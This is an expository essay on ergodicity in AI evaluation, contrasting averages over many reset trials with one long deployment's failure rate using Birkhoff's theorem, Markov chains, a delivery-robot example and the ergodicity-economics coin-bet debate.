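# Ergodicity and AI evaluation: when averages over many independent runs do not describe one deployed system over time

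## The average over many runs and the average along one run

Developers usually test an AI system on many short tasks, starting each from a clean state, and report the share that failed. But an assistant that handles a company's invoices may work for months without a full reset, and its memory, its files and the effects of its earlier mistakes carry over from one task to the next. The developer measures an average over many separate runs, while the customer's results depend on the average over time along a single run. Ergodicity is the mathematical condition under which these two averages agree. The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics, where physicists had to relate calculations about imaginary collections of gases to measurements on one real gas.

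An evaluator therefore typically has thousands of results from clean starts, but has to assess one system that will be left running. If 10% of the tests failed, the system may also fail about 10% of its tasks in use, but the test results alone don't establish that.

### A table of outcomes

A *run* is one history of a system. A *trial* is a short run that starts from a reset state and ends in one score. A *deployment* is a system left in use over many tasks without a full reset. *Carried state* is whatever persists from one task to the next, such as context, memory, files, permissions and changes made in the world.

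Now give each run a row and each task a column, and write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Run 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Run 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Run 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
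| Run 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Run 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Run 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Run 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Share failed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | |

The entry for run $i$ at task $t$ is $X_{i,t}$. The *ensemble average* at task $t$ is the average down that task's column, defined as the limit of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_{i,t}$ as the number of runs $N$ grows. The *time average* of run $i$ is the average along that run's row, defined as the limit of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_{i,t}$ as the number of tasks $n$ grows.

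A deployment supplies one row. Trials supply only the first column: an evaluator who runs ten thousand of them has ten thousand rows with a single cell in each. The average of that first column is the *fresh-start failure rate*, and it describes a system just after a reset. In the table every column averages 10% and no row does. (The numbers are neater than chance would make them, but the pattern is a real possibility.)

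### One real gas and many imaginary ones

Physicists can measure the pressure of a single gas, but they can't predict the result by following every molecule, so they calculate an average over all the states the gas could be in. In 1871 Ludwig Boltzmann introduced a hypothesis that would justify using this average for a single gas. *Modern ergodic theory* (Lebowitz and Penrose, 1973) quotes James Clerk Maxwell's statement of the hypothesis, that a system left to itself "will, sooner or later, pass through every phase" that its energy allows. A phase here is the system's complete dynamical state, meaning the position and momentum of every particle. If the hypothesis held, all systems with the same energy would travel the same path and differ only in where they were on it, so their averages over infinite time would be equal.

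Arthur Rosenthal and Michel Plancherel proved in 1913 that the hypothesis is false whenever the set of states with a given energy has more than one dimension. Van Lith (2001) explains in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* that it fails because a path is a one-dimensional curve and cannot fill a surface of higher dimension. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest had already named a weaker property, in which the path comes arbitrarily close to every state. But nobody has proved that this property is enough to make the averages equal.

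The other half of the comparison is the ensemble, an infinite collection of imagined copies of the entire system, which are in different states and do not interact. It is named after Josiah Willard Gibbs, though Frigg and Werndl point out in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) that Boltzmann used ensembles too. A batch of independent trials is close to a physical version of an ensemble, except that every trial begins from the same reset.

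Physicists then need a way to relate the ensemble to the single gas they measure. In *Can Somebody Please Say What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says?*, Frigg and Werndl (2018) describe the usual one, the averaging principle, which holds that a measurement on a single system in equilibrium yields the ensemble average. They consulted around thirty textbooks and found that about two thirds state the principle explicitly, while the rest rely on it tacitly. Some treat it as the primary assumption of the subject, and others warn that no general proof exists. An evaluator who reads a 10% failure rate in trials as a forecast of 10% failures in one deployment is using the same principle, with less experience to support it.

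John von Neumann and George Birkhoff each proved a theorem connecting the two averages. They published in the same journal in 1931 and 1932, some sixty years after Boltzmann posed the problem, according to the historical survey *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*. Von Neumann proved that the mean squared gap between the finite average and its limit shrinks to zero. Birkhoff's theorem is about individual runs, so it is the relevant one for somebody with a single deployment.

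### Birkhoff's theorem

Let $x$ be the complete state of a system, let $T$ be the rule that moves the state on by one step, and let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over states. The theorem assumes that $T$ preserves $\mu$: if a large collection of copies follows the distribution $\mu$ now, it still follows $\mu$ one step later. A process of this kind is *stationary*, meaning that it has the same statistical properties at every point in time. Finally, let $f$ be the quantity of interest, for instance 1 in states where the system fails a task and 0 elsewhere. Then for almost every starting state $x$ the limit

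$$f^*(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} f(T^j x)$$

exists, and it has two properties: $f^*(Tx) = f^*(x)$ and $\int f^*\,d\mu = \int f\,d\mu$. This is the version in the lecture notes *The Birkhoff & Maximal Ergodic Theorems*.

Almost every run has a time average, meaning that the runs without one have total probability zero. This average does not depend on where in the run one starts counting. Averaging the time averages of all the runs gives the ensemble average.

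The theorem also covers processes that involve chance, although the rule $T$ looks deterministic. Let $x$ be an infinite row of outcomes, and let $T$ delete the first outcome and move the rest one place to the left.

Without ergodicity, different runs can have different time averages. A process is *ergodic* for a measured quantity when the time average of almost every run equals the ensemble average, $f^*(x) = \int f\,d\mu$.

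The time average and the ensemble average agree for every quantity only if the system does not split into parts that its histories never leave. Suppose the possible states divide into two groups, A and B, each with positive probability, and no history ever crosses between them. If $f$ is 1 in A and 0 in B, a run that starts in A has a time average of 1 and a run that starts in B has a time average of 0, while the ensemble average lies strictly between 0 and 1.

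Conversely, suppose there is no such split. Since $f^*$ is constant along each run, the states where $f^*$ exceeds some number $c$ form a group that no run enters or leaves. That group must have probability 0 or 1 for every $c$, so $f^*$ takes a single value on almost every run. That value is the ensemble average, because the mean of the time averages over all runs equals the ensemble average.

Lebowitz and Penrose give the ideal crystal as a physical example of a split. It behaves like a set of separate oscillators, and each mode of vibration keeps the energy it started with. Two crystals with the same total energy can divide it differently among their modes, and that difference will never disappear.

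### Half fail 20% of tasks and half fail none

A simple counterexample is a system with two kinds of deployment. Each deployment has an even chance of being either kind, and its kind is set at the start and never changes. One kind fails each task with probability 20%, independently of the other tasks, while the other kind never fails.

The ensemble average is $\frac12 \times 20\% + \frac12 \times 0\% = 10\%$ at every task, but no customer's deployment has that failure rate in the long run. The time average is 20% for a deployment of the first kind and 0% for one of the second.

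The process is stationary, meaning that the chance of seeing any particular pattern of successes and failures is the same whether one starts watching at task 1 or at task 5,000. It is still not ergodic, because the initial choice permanently places each run in one of two groups.

Trials cannot reveal this. Ten thousand trials, each with a fresh draw of the kind, produce about 1,000 failures. Ten thousand trials of a system in which *every* deployment fails 10% of its tasks also produce about 1,000 failures. Running more trials estimates the 10% more precisely but does not distinguish the two situations, because that requires at least two cells from the same row.

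The 10% figure is the correct probability that a randomly chosen deployment will fail its next task, before anyone has observed it. Once that deployment fails a task, the probability that it will fail the next one is 20%, because only one kind of deployment fails at all. As a forecast of the share of tasks that this customer will see fail, 10% is off by ten percentage points, whichever kind the customer has.

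The example fits a general pattern. Van Lith describes a theorem of Bruno de Finetti about sequences whose probability depends only on how many successes and failures they contain, not on their order. Every infinite sequence of this kind behaves as if somebody had drawn a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and then kept tossing it. The ergodic decomposition theorem is a similar result for dynamical systems: a stationary process that isn't ergodic is a mixture of ergodic ones. In AI evaluation, the bag may hold many coins with only slightly different biases, but the structure is the same.

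### What the word applies to

Ergodicity is a property of a process together with a measured quantity. The same model can take part in many processes, so the question of whether a given model is ergodic has no definite answer.

In the half-and-half case, the two averages disagree for failures, but they agree for reply length if both kinds of deployment write 200 words on average. They would also agree for failures if the operator reset the system after every task, so that the kind was drawn again each time. Every row would then average 10% in the long run, with the same model and the same tasks. The mathematical literature often uses a stricter sense, in which a system counts as ergodic only if the averages agree for *all* measurable quantities, but an evaluator predicting one failure rate needs them to agree only for that rate.

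Ergodicity is also different from randomness. The half-and-half process is random but not ergodic, while Lebowitz and Penrose show that a single frictionless oscillator is ergodic even though it involves no chance.

An ergodic process can still produce outcomes that depend on one another. Suppose a system fails exactly every tenth task, starting at a random point in the cycle. Each column and each row averages 10%, so the process is stationary and ergodic, yet anyone who sees one failure can predict the rest of the row. Lebowitz and Penrose arrange the properties of dynamical systems in a hierarchy with ergodicity at the bottom. Above it is mixing, in which the effect of an ensemble's starting arrangement fades over time, and at the top are Bernoulli systems, which can look as random as a roulette wheel. Van Lith notes that only systems at the top give independent repetitions. Ergodicity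 therefore fixes the long-run share of failures but not whether they come singly or in long streaks, which can matter a great deal to the people who have to deal with them.

The every-tenth-task system also shows a problem with testing from a clean start. Suppose a reset always returns the system to the beginning of its cycle, so that it succeeds nine times and then fails. If every trial scores the first task after a reset, the fresh-start failure rate is 0%, even though every deployment fails 10% of its tasks. This is consistent with Birkhoff's theorem, because the theorem's ensemble average is taken over the stationary distribution $\mu$, while the trials sampled a single point in the cycle. So even for an ergodic process, an evaluator who relies on trials needs some reason to think that the state just after a reset is representative, or that the test runs long enough for the starting state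 to stop mattering (roughly, the process's mixing time).

### Infinite time and finite deployments

One reservation among physicists is that the theorem concerns infinite time, and no measurement lasts that long. Van Lith points out that an average over a finite period can differ appreciably from the infinite-time average, and that one cannot infer the second from the first without knowing the rate of convergence, which ergodicity does not provide.

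If each deployment in the half-and-half example can switch kind after any task with probability one in a million, the process becomes ergodic. Every deployment eventually spends half its time in each condition, so every long-run time average is 10%. But over a deployment of 10,000 tasks, about 99% of systems never switch, and their owners still see a failure rate near 20% or exactly zero. The theorem holds, but it is useless to these owners because their deployments are too short for the time average to approach 10%.

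Physicists usually defend the infinite-time limit by pointing out that measurements last very long on the scale of molecules. *Probability Turns Material* (2024) puts the length at $10^{12}$ or more microscopic time units, which makes the limit a good idealization. A deployment of a few thousand tasks has no such margin, and neither do some physical systems. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam simulated a set of coupled oscillators, starting with all the energy in one mode. They expected it to spread evenly, but most of it stayed in a few modes. We can't tell from a finite run like theirs whether the energy would never spread or would just take a very long time.

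The philosophers John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that ergodicity does not explain the success of statistical mechanics. As van Lith sets out their reasoning, the systems physicists study are typically not ergodic, yet ensemble averages predict their behaviour well. Something else must explain the success in those cases, and it would presumably explain the ergodic cases too, so ergodicity is not needed for the explanation.

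In *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, Frigg and Werndl (2011) defend the use of ergodicity to explain how gases behave. Much of the case against ergodicity relies on a theorem of Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser, which shows that some very regular systems keep non-ergodic regions when slightly disturbed. Frigg and Werndl object that the theorem holds only for extremely small disturbances. They quote a physicist's estimate that one version of the proof requires the disturbance to be weaker than the gravitational pull of a moving bacterium in Australia on a football in Spain. Molecules in a real gas repel one another far too strongly for the theorem to apply. Frigg and Werndl also argue that the explanation doesn't require full ergodicity. It is enough for a system to be *epsilon-ergodic*, meaning ergodic outside a set of states with some very small probability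 $\varepsilon$, and they cite mathematical and numerical evidence that gases meet this condition.

The reply seems persuasive for gases, since it explains why a gas spreads through its container and mostly stays spread. But it is narrower than the textbook argument, because it does not show that measurements are infinite time averages, a claim that the same two philosophers reject in their 2018 paper. The wider argument continues in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says* (Wallace, 2024), which answers that paper by defending "bare probabilism", the view that the theory gives probabilities for events and that we should read nothing more into it.

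Whoever is right, physicists have a long record of ensemble averages that match measured values. They also mostly care about bulk quantities such as pressure, which a tiny group of exceptional states does not affect. Someone worried about rare failures cannot ignore the exceptions so easily. Suppose one deployment in a thousand fails half its tasks, and the rest never fail. That process is epsilon-ergodic with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and its ensemble average failure rate is only 0.05%, but all the failures occur in the deployments that the definition leaves out.

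## Deciding what the deployment claim is about

Suppose a developer tells customers that its assistant "fails 0.1% of the time", and 10,000 customers each give it 1,000 tasks. It may be that every deployment fails each task independently with probability 0.1%, or that 1% of deployments fail a tenth of their tasks and the rest never fail. The developer should expect 10,000 failures either way. In the first case, customers average about one failure each. In the second, about 100 customers have around 100 failures each and the others have none. The developer's claim fits both cases, so a customer who wants to rely on it has to ask whether 0.1% is the failure rate of each deployment or an average across deployments.

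### Five quantities behind one percentage

Let $p_t$, the ensemble average at task $t$, be the probability that a randomly chosen deployment fails its $t$-th task. Let $F_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{i,t}$ be the share of deployment $i$'s first $T$ tasks that it fails.

| Quantity | Formula | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures across $M$ deployments | $M\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ | A developer with 10,000 customers, who has to staff a support desk |
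| Long-run failure share in one deployment | $\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_{i,t}$ | A hospital that will use one system for years and can correct each failure |
| Chance of at least one failure within $T$ tasks | $1-\Pr(X_{i,1}=\dots=X_{i,T}=0)$ | A hospital where one failure could kill a patient |
| Time to first failure | $\tau_i=\min\{t : X_{i,t}=1\}$ | Whoever schedules inspections or resets |
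| Spread between deployments | $\mathrm{Var}(F_i)$, or $\Pr(F_i>c)$ for some limit $c$ | A developer who promises every customer a minimum standard |

The first quantity is the same in the even and uneven cases, but all the others differ. The long-run share is 0.1% for every customer in the even case, while in the uneven case it is 10% for some customers and zero for the rest. The chance that a given customer sees at least one failure in 1,000 tasks is about 63% in the even case and 1% in the uneven one.

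The time to first failure is a random variable, so a forecast of it needs a summary such as the mean or the median. In the even case the mean is 1,000 tasks and the median is 693, because a few deployments run for a very long time before they fail. In the uneven case the mean is infinite because most deployments never fail, but an unlucky customer waits only ten tasks on average for the first failure.

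A claim about the spread also needs a horizon. Over 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation of $F_i$ is about 0.1 percentage points in the even case and 1 point in the uneven case. Over 100,000 tasks, it falls to 0.01 points in the even case because chance variation within each deployment averages out. It stays at 1 point in the uneven case because lasting differences between deployments don't shrink with more use.

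### What holds without ergodicity

The expected number of failures in one deployment's first $T$ tasks is always

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{i,t}\right]=\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t .$$

In a table with one row per run, one column per task and a 1 for each failure, the 1s add up to the same total by row or by column. Dividing that total by the number of runs shows that the average number of failures per run equals the sum of the column averages, which are each task's failure rate across runs. This holds even if failures cluster, deployments differ permanently or the failure rate drifts.

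But trials estimate only the first term, $p_1$, and only if the test tasks resemble the first tasks of real deployments. Multiplying $p_1$ by $T$ gives the right total only if the later rates average $p_1$. If the failure rate climbs steadily from 0.1% at task 1 to 0.3% at task 1,000, a deployment will have two failures on average over those tasks, but the estimate from the trials will be one.

Anyone who knows all the $p_t$ can also put upper limits on two of the other quantities. The chance of at least one failure within $T$ tasks can't exceed the expected number of failures, so at a steady 0.1% it is at most 10% over 100 tasks. The proportion of deployments that fail a share $c$ or more of their tasks can't exceed the average share divided by $c$. With an average of 0.1%, at most 1% of deployments can fail a tenth or more of their tasks, and the uneven case almost reaches this limit. Both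 limits are often loose. At 1,000 tasks, the first is 100% and so gives no information.

For the developer with 10,000 customers, the expected total is also a good forecast of the actual total, provided that the deployments fail independently. An update that broke all of them on the same day would make the forecast wrong. Similarly, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, allow that the expected value of a monetary gamble can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, though they set this case aside to focus on individuals. The hospital has only one deployment, which is one row of the table, and no group with which to pool its outcome.

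### Two different errors

An evaluator can go wrong by *measuring the wrong moment*, using $p_1$ when the claim depends on $p_2$, $p_3$ and so on. Even with every $p_t$ right, the evaluator can still err by *applying a correct average to a single case*.

Trials can measure the wrong moment, or their average can fail to describe individual customers, and either error can occur without the other. Trials of the system that fails on every tenth task found no failures because they were run just after a reset, but the correct average of 10% would have described every customer. Trials of the half-and-half system give the correct average of 10% for every task, but each customer's own failure rate is either 20% or zero.

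Running more trials fixes neither error. Scoring tasks that come later in a run fixes the first but isn't enough to fix the second. If an evaluator tests fifty long deployments of the half-and-half system and reports the mean of their failure shares, the result is again 10%, because averaging removes the differences between deployments. To fix the second error, the report has to give each of the fifty shares separately.

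### The delivery robot

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses these averages for systems that learn by collecting rewards, using the example of a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot for good. A safe route avoids the crowd but takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average for one trip, $0.99\times 90\approx 89$ points against 80, but only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of robots that use it survive 100 trips.

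The 89 points are the expected reward for the first trip only, and most of the problem comes from measuring at that point rather than from using an expected value. A robot can earn on trip $t$ only if it has survived that far, so the expected reward on that trip is $90\times 0.99^t$, which is about 54 points by trip 50 and 33 by trip 100. Over the first 100 trips, the expected total is 5,649 points for the direct route and 8,000 for the safe one. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. (Safe trips take twice as long, so if both robots work for the same number of time steps, the safe one pulls ahead only after about 1,900 steps.) An owner of 10,000 robots who cares only about the fleet's total should therefore also choose the safe route for a long campaign, and the direct one for a campaign of ten trips.

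On the direct route, the two averages agree in the very long run. Almost every robot's time average is zero, and the ensemble average also falls towards zero. The direct route therefore meets Baumann and colleagues' weaker definition of ergodicity, which requires only that the averages agree eventually.

The second error is to take the 5,649-point average as a forecast for one robot. About 37% of robots finish 100 trips with 9,000 points. The rest stop with between 0 and 8,910, depending on when an encounter in the crowd ended their run. The paper's clearest case of this error is a variant in which the robot may work in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. A route chosen for the average of the two places may be wrong for both.

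In the robot example, the expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. Trials of a single trip give a failure rate of 1%, whether the evaluator counts destroyed robots or missed deliveries. Multiplying that rate by 100 trips predicts one failure per robot. But the expected number of destructions is 0.63, because a robot can be destroyed only once, and the expected number of missed deliveries is about 37, because a destroyed robot misses every remaining delivery. An evaluator of software agents faces the same choice when an agent locks itself out of an account on task 40 and can do nothing useful on the next 60.

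### A bet with a growing mean and shrinking fortunes

Peters and Gell-Mann analyse the best-known example of the second error, a bet on a fair coin. The player stakes all their wealth each round. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$. This rate is the same in every round, so the error does not come from measuring at the wrong time.

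For a single player the factors multiply. Over a long run about half the tosses are heads, and one head and one tail together give $1.5\times 0.6=0.9$. More exactly, if $W_T$ is wealth after $T$ rounds, the law of large numbers applies to its logarithm:

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\to\;\tfrac12\ln 1.5+\tfrac12\ln 0.6\approx-0.053 .$$

Almost every single history therefore shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run.

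The mean and the typical outcome already differ after two rounds. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer lists the outcomes for a player who starts with \$100: \$36 with probability 25%, \$90 with probability 50% and \$225 with probability 25%. The mean is \$110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the mean is about \$13,150, the median is 52 cents, and only 14% of players are ahead.

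The growing mean comes from a tiny number of very lucky players, as *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) also points out. More than half of the mean after 100 rounds comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which together have a probability of about 16 in a million. A simulation of a few thousand players would probably contain none of them. Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players who staked everything, and all ten ended close to zero. When they let proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, choose how much to stake, it also lost money, but more slowly.

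The averages differ here because gains and losses compound. For comparison, Peters and Gell-Mann use a version in which the player starts with \$1, and heads always adds 50 cents and tails always takes away 40 cents, however much the player has. Average wealth in that version grows by 5 cents a round, and so does each player's wealth in the long run.

The compounding bet is a better warning about forecasts of damage than about forecasts of failure rates. A deployment can fail at most all of its tasks, so histories with a probability of 16 in a million can add at most 0.0016 percentage points to the average share of tasks failed. The damage from failures has no such limit. If an agent's mistake in a company's accounts carries over into later entries and grows, the average loss may come almost entirely from a few disasters that no test has sampled.

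### What the bet shows about decisions

The physicist Ole Peters has built a research programme called ergodicity economics around examples like this one. He uses it to challenge expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. In that theory, each amount of money $x$ has a subjective value $u(x)$, called its utility, and a person should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Peters holds that a person should instead use the time average and choose whatever makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

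Peters and Adamou (2018) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that a probability-weighted average is of no use to an individual unless either many people actually pool their results, or the quantity is ergodic and the person waits long enough for the time average to settle. They consider a player whose utility is the amount of money owned. Under expected utility theory, this player should accept the compounding bet every time, but doing so will almost certainly leave the player with less utility. For this bet, the theory gives the growth-maximizing answer only if utility is the logarithm of wealth.

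Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory compares probability distributions over outcomes and applies to one person making one choice. The average can be a sensible basis for choosing even if nobody receives it.

They also give a counterexample to Peters's rule. A person with \$10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, so the person is certain to end with less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 99.99%, and otherwise multiplies it by $10^{-200{,}000}$. B gives the person a better than 99.9% chance of ending with \$10 million. But the average growth rate, in powers of ten per round, is $-3$ for A and about $0.9999-20\approx-19$ for B, so under Peters's rule the person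 should choose A, even though practically everyone would choose B.

*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes ergodicity economics as an old idea, growth maximization, with a new metaphysical justification. It argues that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ford adds that expected utility theory can also handle repeated bets. Two rounds of the coin bet are the same as a single bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of a large gain, as long as the player cares only about the final amount.

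The disagreement affects how much an investor should put into a risky asset. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two answers for an asset whose expected return exceeds the safe return by $m$ and whose volatility is $\sigma$. The growth rule gives $m/\sigma^2$ as the fraction of the investor's money to put in. Expected utility theory, with a common family of utility functions, gives $m/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, where $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk. If $m$ is 4% and $\sigma$ is 20%, an investor following the growth rule puts all their money into the risky asset, while an expected-utility investor with $\gamma=2$ puts in half. The two answers agree only when $\gamma=1$, which is logarithmic utility. Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions beyond problems of this kind.

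Peters and Adamou answer that their theory is testable because it predicts that people's apparent attitude to risk will change when gains start to compound, and they cite experiments in which it did. Doctor and colleagues had already criticized one such experiment, by Meder and colleagues, in which participants chose between gambles for 312 rounds. The results were added to a running total in one condition and multiplied it in the other. The critics object that multiplied results are harder to judge, which could make people more cautious for reasons unrelated to growth rates.

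Ole Peters is also one of the eleven authors who replied to Ford and Kay. In their *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues argue that Ford and Kay misread the theory as applying only where uncertainty has practically vanished. They say that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that this is why experiments could distinguish its predictions from those of expected utility theory. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay deny the misreading and say their criticism remains unanswered.

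The critics seem right that expected utility theory can handle the coin bet. A player with logarithmic utility refuses it, and utility doesn't have to be linear in money under the theory. Peters's warning is still useful to people who look only at the mean, and developers usually report test results as means.

Someone who is only predicting failures doesn't have to take a side. Both camps accept that 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, but disagree about what a player should do with that information. Similarly, a hospital's dislike of risk affects whether it accepts a given chance of a failure in its next 1,000 tasks, but doesn't change that chance.

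The counterexample from Doctor and colleagues does apply to prediction, because it depends on the short horizon. Over three rounds, process B almost never produces the catastrophe that dominates its long-run growth rate. Similarly, a hospital that will replace its system after 1,000 tasks needs a forecast for those 1,000 tasks, even if it knows exactly what share of tasks the system would fail in the long run.

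## Checking when one long run matches the average of many

A customer's own failure rate may or may not match the average over many deployments, depending on what the system carries from one task to the next. An evaluator can model this with a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each task is one step, and the state is the condition of the deployment when the task begins.

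The state has to include everything that can affect later tasks. In *Introduction to MCMC*, a guide to simulation with Markov chains, Geyer notes that a program that keeps making random changes to a variable $x$ is a Markov chain if $x$ is the program's entire state, but may not be one otherwise. For an assistant that handles invoices, the state would include its context, memory, files, permissions and the entries it has already made in the accounts. It would also include facts that nobody has recorded, such as which kind of deployment a customer has in the half-and-half example.

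The latest success or failure is usually not enough to determine a deployment's chance of failing its next task. In the half-and-half example, a deployment that has just succeeded may have a 20% chance of failing next time or no chance, and a failure two hundred tasks ago would show which.

### A service that remembers nothing

The simplest case is a stateless service, one that keeps no memory of earlier requests, receiving independent requests from a fixed distribution. Suppose each request to a translation service has a 10% chance of being hard. Hard requests fail 10% of the time and easy ones never fail, so each request has a 1% chance of failing. By the law of large numbers, the failure rate across many copies of the service and the failure rate over one copy's history both approach 1%.

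Trials work well here if the test requests have the same mix as customers' requests. An evaluator can also forecast how much failure rates will vary between customers. Over 10,000 requests, about 95% of customers will see between 0.8% and 1.2% fail. Some requests are harder than others, but this doesn't matter when every customer draws from the same mix. A customer who sent only hard requests would see 10% fail.

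### Two theorems for systems that remember

Baumann and colleagues prove two theorems about rewards in chains with a finite number of states. The theorems also apply to failures if one scores each failure as 1 and each success as 0.

A chain is *irreducible* if it can get from any state to any other, perhaps in several steps. It is *aperiodic* if it isn't locked into a cycle of fixed length, as the system that fails every tenth task is. A *stationary distribution* gives each state $s$ a probability $\pi(s)$, and one more step leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Let $q(s)$ be the chance of failing a task that begins in state $s$.

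According to the first theorem, if an irreducible and aperiodic chain starts in a state drawn from its stationary distribution, the ensemble average at *every* task equals the time average of almost every run. Both are

$$\rho=\sum_s \pi(s)\,q(s).$$

The ensemble average has this value at task 1 because the chain starts in distribution $\pi$, and it keeps this value because each step preserves $\pi$. The time average has the same value because, by a version of the law of large numbers for Markov chains, a long run spends a share $\pi(s)$ of its time in each state $s$.

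Trials rarely meet the starting condition because each reset puts the system into one particular state, often with an empty memory and no unfinished work. A long deployment may hardly ever return to that state.

The second theorem drops that condition and also allows transient states, which the chain eventually leaves for good. The remaining states form *recurrent classes*, sets of states that the chain never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. If the chain is aperiodic and has only one recurrent class, then wherever the chain starts, the ensemble average at task $t$ approaches $\rho$ as $t$ grows, and the time average of almost every run is also $\rho$. Every run ends up in the same class, and the finite stretch before it gets there does not affect an infinite average. But the theorem does not constrain $p_1$, the rate that trials estimate.

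These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the failure rate is the same in every state, the averages agree however many classes there are. The first theorem doesn't need aperiodicity either, since the every-tenth-task system has a failure rate of 10% at every task if it starts at a random point in its cycle. The second theorem does need it, because if a reset always returns that system to the start of its cycle, the ensemble average is 0% for nine tasks and 100% for the tenth, and this pattern repeats forever. Baumann and colleagues think such cycles are rare in practice, because they usually break if the system has some chance of staying in even one state.

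The restriction to finitely many states may matter more for AI agents. An agent that keeps a log of everything it has done never returns to an earlier state, so its chain has no recurrent class. The evaluator then has to argue that the features of the log that affect failures, such as whether it contains a wrong account number, appear and disappear over time.

### One absorbing state or two

The smallest possible recurrent class is a single *absorbing state*, which the chain cannot leave once it has entered. Whether a chain has one absorbing state or several makes a great difference, though people often treat absorbing states in general as the standard example of non-ergodicity.

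Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each task of locking itself out of an account it needs, which makes it fail that task and all later ones. It never fails otherwise. Trials of a single task give a failure rate of 0.1%. The ensemble average at task $t$ is $1-0.999^t$, which is 63% at task 1,000 and over 99% at task 5,000. The agent eventually locks itself out in every run, so the time average and the ensemble average both approach 100%, as the second theorem predicts. As with the delivery robot, the trials were misleading because they measured failure at the wrong moment, in this case the first task.

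Baumann and colleagues are unclear on this point when they list the cases in which ergodicity breaks down. They include absorbing states because these make a chain reducible, and they mention their destroyed robot. But their second theorem doesn't require irreducibility. If the chain can reach an absorbing state from every other state, that state is its only recurrent class, so the chain fails only the stricter definition, which requires the averages to agree at every task.

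An absorbing state can also be desirable. *The 4/$\delta$ Bound* (2025) analyses a loop in which a language model refines its work until a verifier accepts it, and the only absorbing state is "Verified". Every run in the paper's mathematical model eventually succeeds, even if most first attempts fail.

Now give the first agent a second way to settle down. At each task it also has a 0.3% chance of saving a script that handles every later task correctly. There are now two absorbing states, and the classical theory of absorbing chains gives the chance of ending in each. Let the matrix $Q$ hold the chances of moving between transient states and $R$ the chances of moving from those into each absorbing state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's work on a single task as a chain that ends in either success or failure, uses the matrix

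$$N=(I-Q)^{-1},$$

which gives the expected number of visits to each transient state. The product $NR$ then gives the chances of ending in each absorbing state. This agent has one transient state, in which it stays with probability 99.6%. So $N=1/0.004=250$ tasks, and the chances of ending locked out or with the script are $250\times0.001=25\%$ and $250\times0.003=75\%$.

The ensemble average failure rate approaches 25%, but no single deployment has that rate in the long run, because a quarter of them end up failing every task and the rest end up failing none. The deployments split into two groups, as in the half-and-half example, but here they are all identical at task 1 and diverge later by chance. Checking that every customer receives the same software would therefore not rule out a permanent split.

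It is hard to show from records that a state is absorbing. If an agent stays in some condition for 1,000 tasks, a 1% chance of escape per task becomes very implausible, but a chance of one in 10,000 does not. Fitting a chain to data can also hide separate classes of states. The program in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* sorts agents' recorded steps into states, counts the moves between them, and adds one to every count so that no move has an estimated probability of zero. This is reasonable when data are sparse, but it makes every state in the fitted chain accessible from every other non-final state, even if the real system has parts with no path between them. An evaluator looking for separate classes should use the raw counts.

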